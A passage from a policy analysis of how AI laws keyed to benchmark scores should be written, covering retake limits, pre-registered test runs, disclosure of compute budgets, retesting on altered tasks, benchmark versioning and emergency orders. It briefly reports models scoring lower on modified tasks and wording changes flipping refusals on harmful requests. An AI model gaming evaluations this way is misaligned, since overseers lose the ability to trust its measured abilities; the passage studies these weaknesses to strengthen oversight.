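A rule can reduce overfitting by requiring the examiner to use each set of questions only once for a legal decision. It should also limit retakes. The clinical system with a true accuracy of 87% would have about a 7% chance of passing if it were allowed three attempts, compared with about 37% if it were allowed 20.

The developer should have to disclose every test run, including those on versions it rejected. The rule could require the developer to register each run before seeing the score, to stop it from leaving out bad results. An examiner who knows that a score is the best of 20 can estimate how much of it is luck, or retest that version on new questions.

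Disclosure also has to cover the test conditions, such as the scaffold, any safety filters and the computation allowed per task. Suppose a model scores 52% with $1 of computation per task and 64% with $100. A law with a 60% trigger has to specify which budget counts. If the law uses the larger budget, the test will capture some of the ability that Caputo says compute thresholds miss.

The examiner can also ask for a second score on modified tasks, such as the altered coding tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 16 points lower. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes in wording alone made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

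The rule should say in advance which score counts when scores differ. Using the higher score is more cautious for a trigger, and using the lower one is more cautious for a pass mark. If the rule doesn't specify, a developer will argue for whichever score suits it.

### Replacing the test

If a law refers to a benchmark only by name, the law's effect can change whenever the benchmark's owner releases a new version, as would have happened with version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. The law should therefore name the version and set a date by which the regulator must replace it. Before that date, the regulator can work out the equivalent threshold for the replacement by running both tests on models released before either test.

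The rule also needs to say what happens if the replacement test is late. If the old test stays in force, developers have longer to train for it. If the duty lapses, they have a reason to delay the new test. A better default would be to require a full evaluation of every model above the compute threshold until the new test is ready.

Even a good test will miss some dangerous models, so regulators need the power to act on other evidence, such as a serious incident or a successful attack by outside testers. The US government has already acted outside its voluntary scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

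Developers may reasonably fear that officials will use such a power arbitrarily. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders offer one way to limit that power. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, but a final order would need a written finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.
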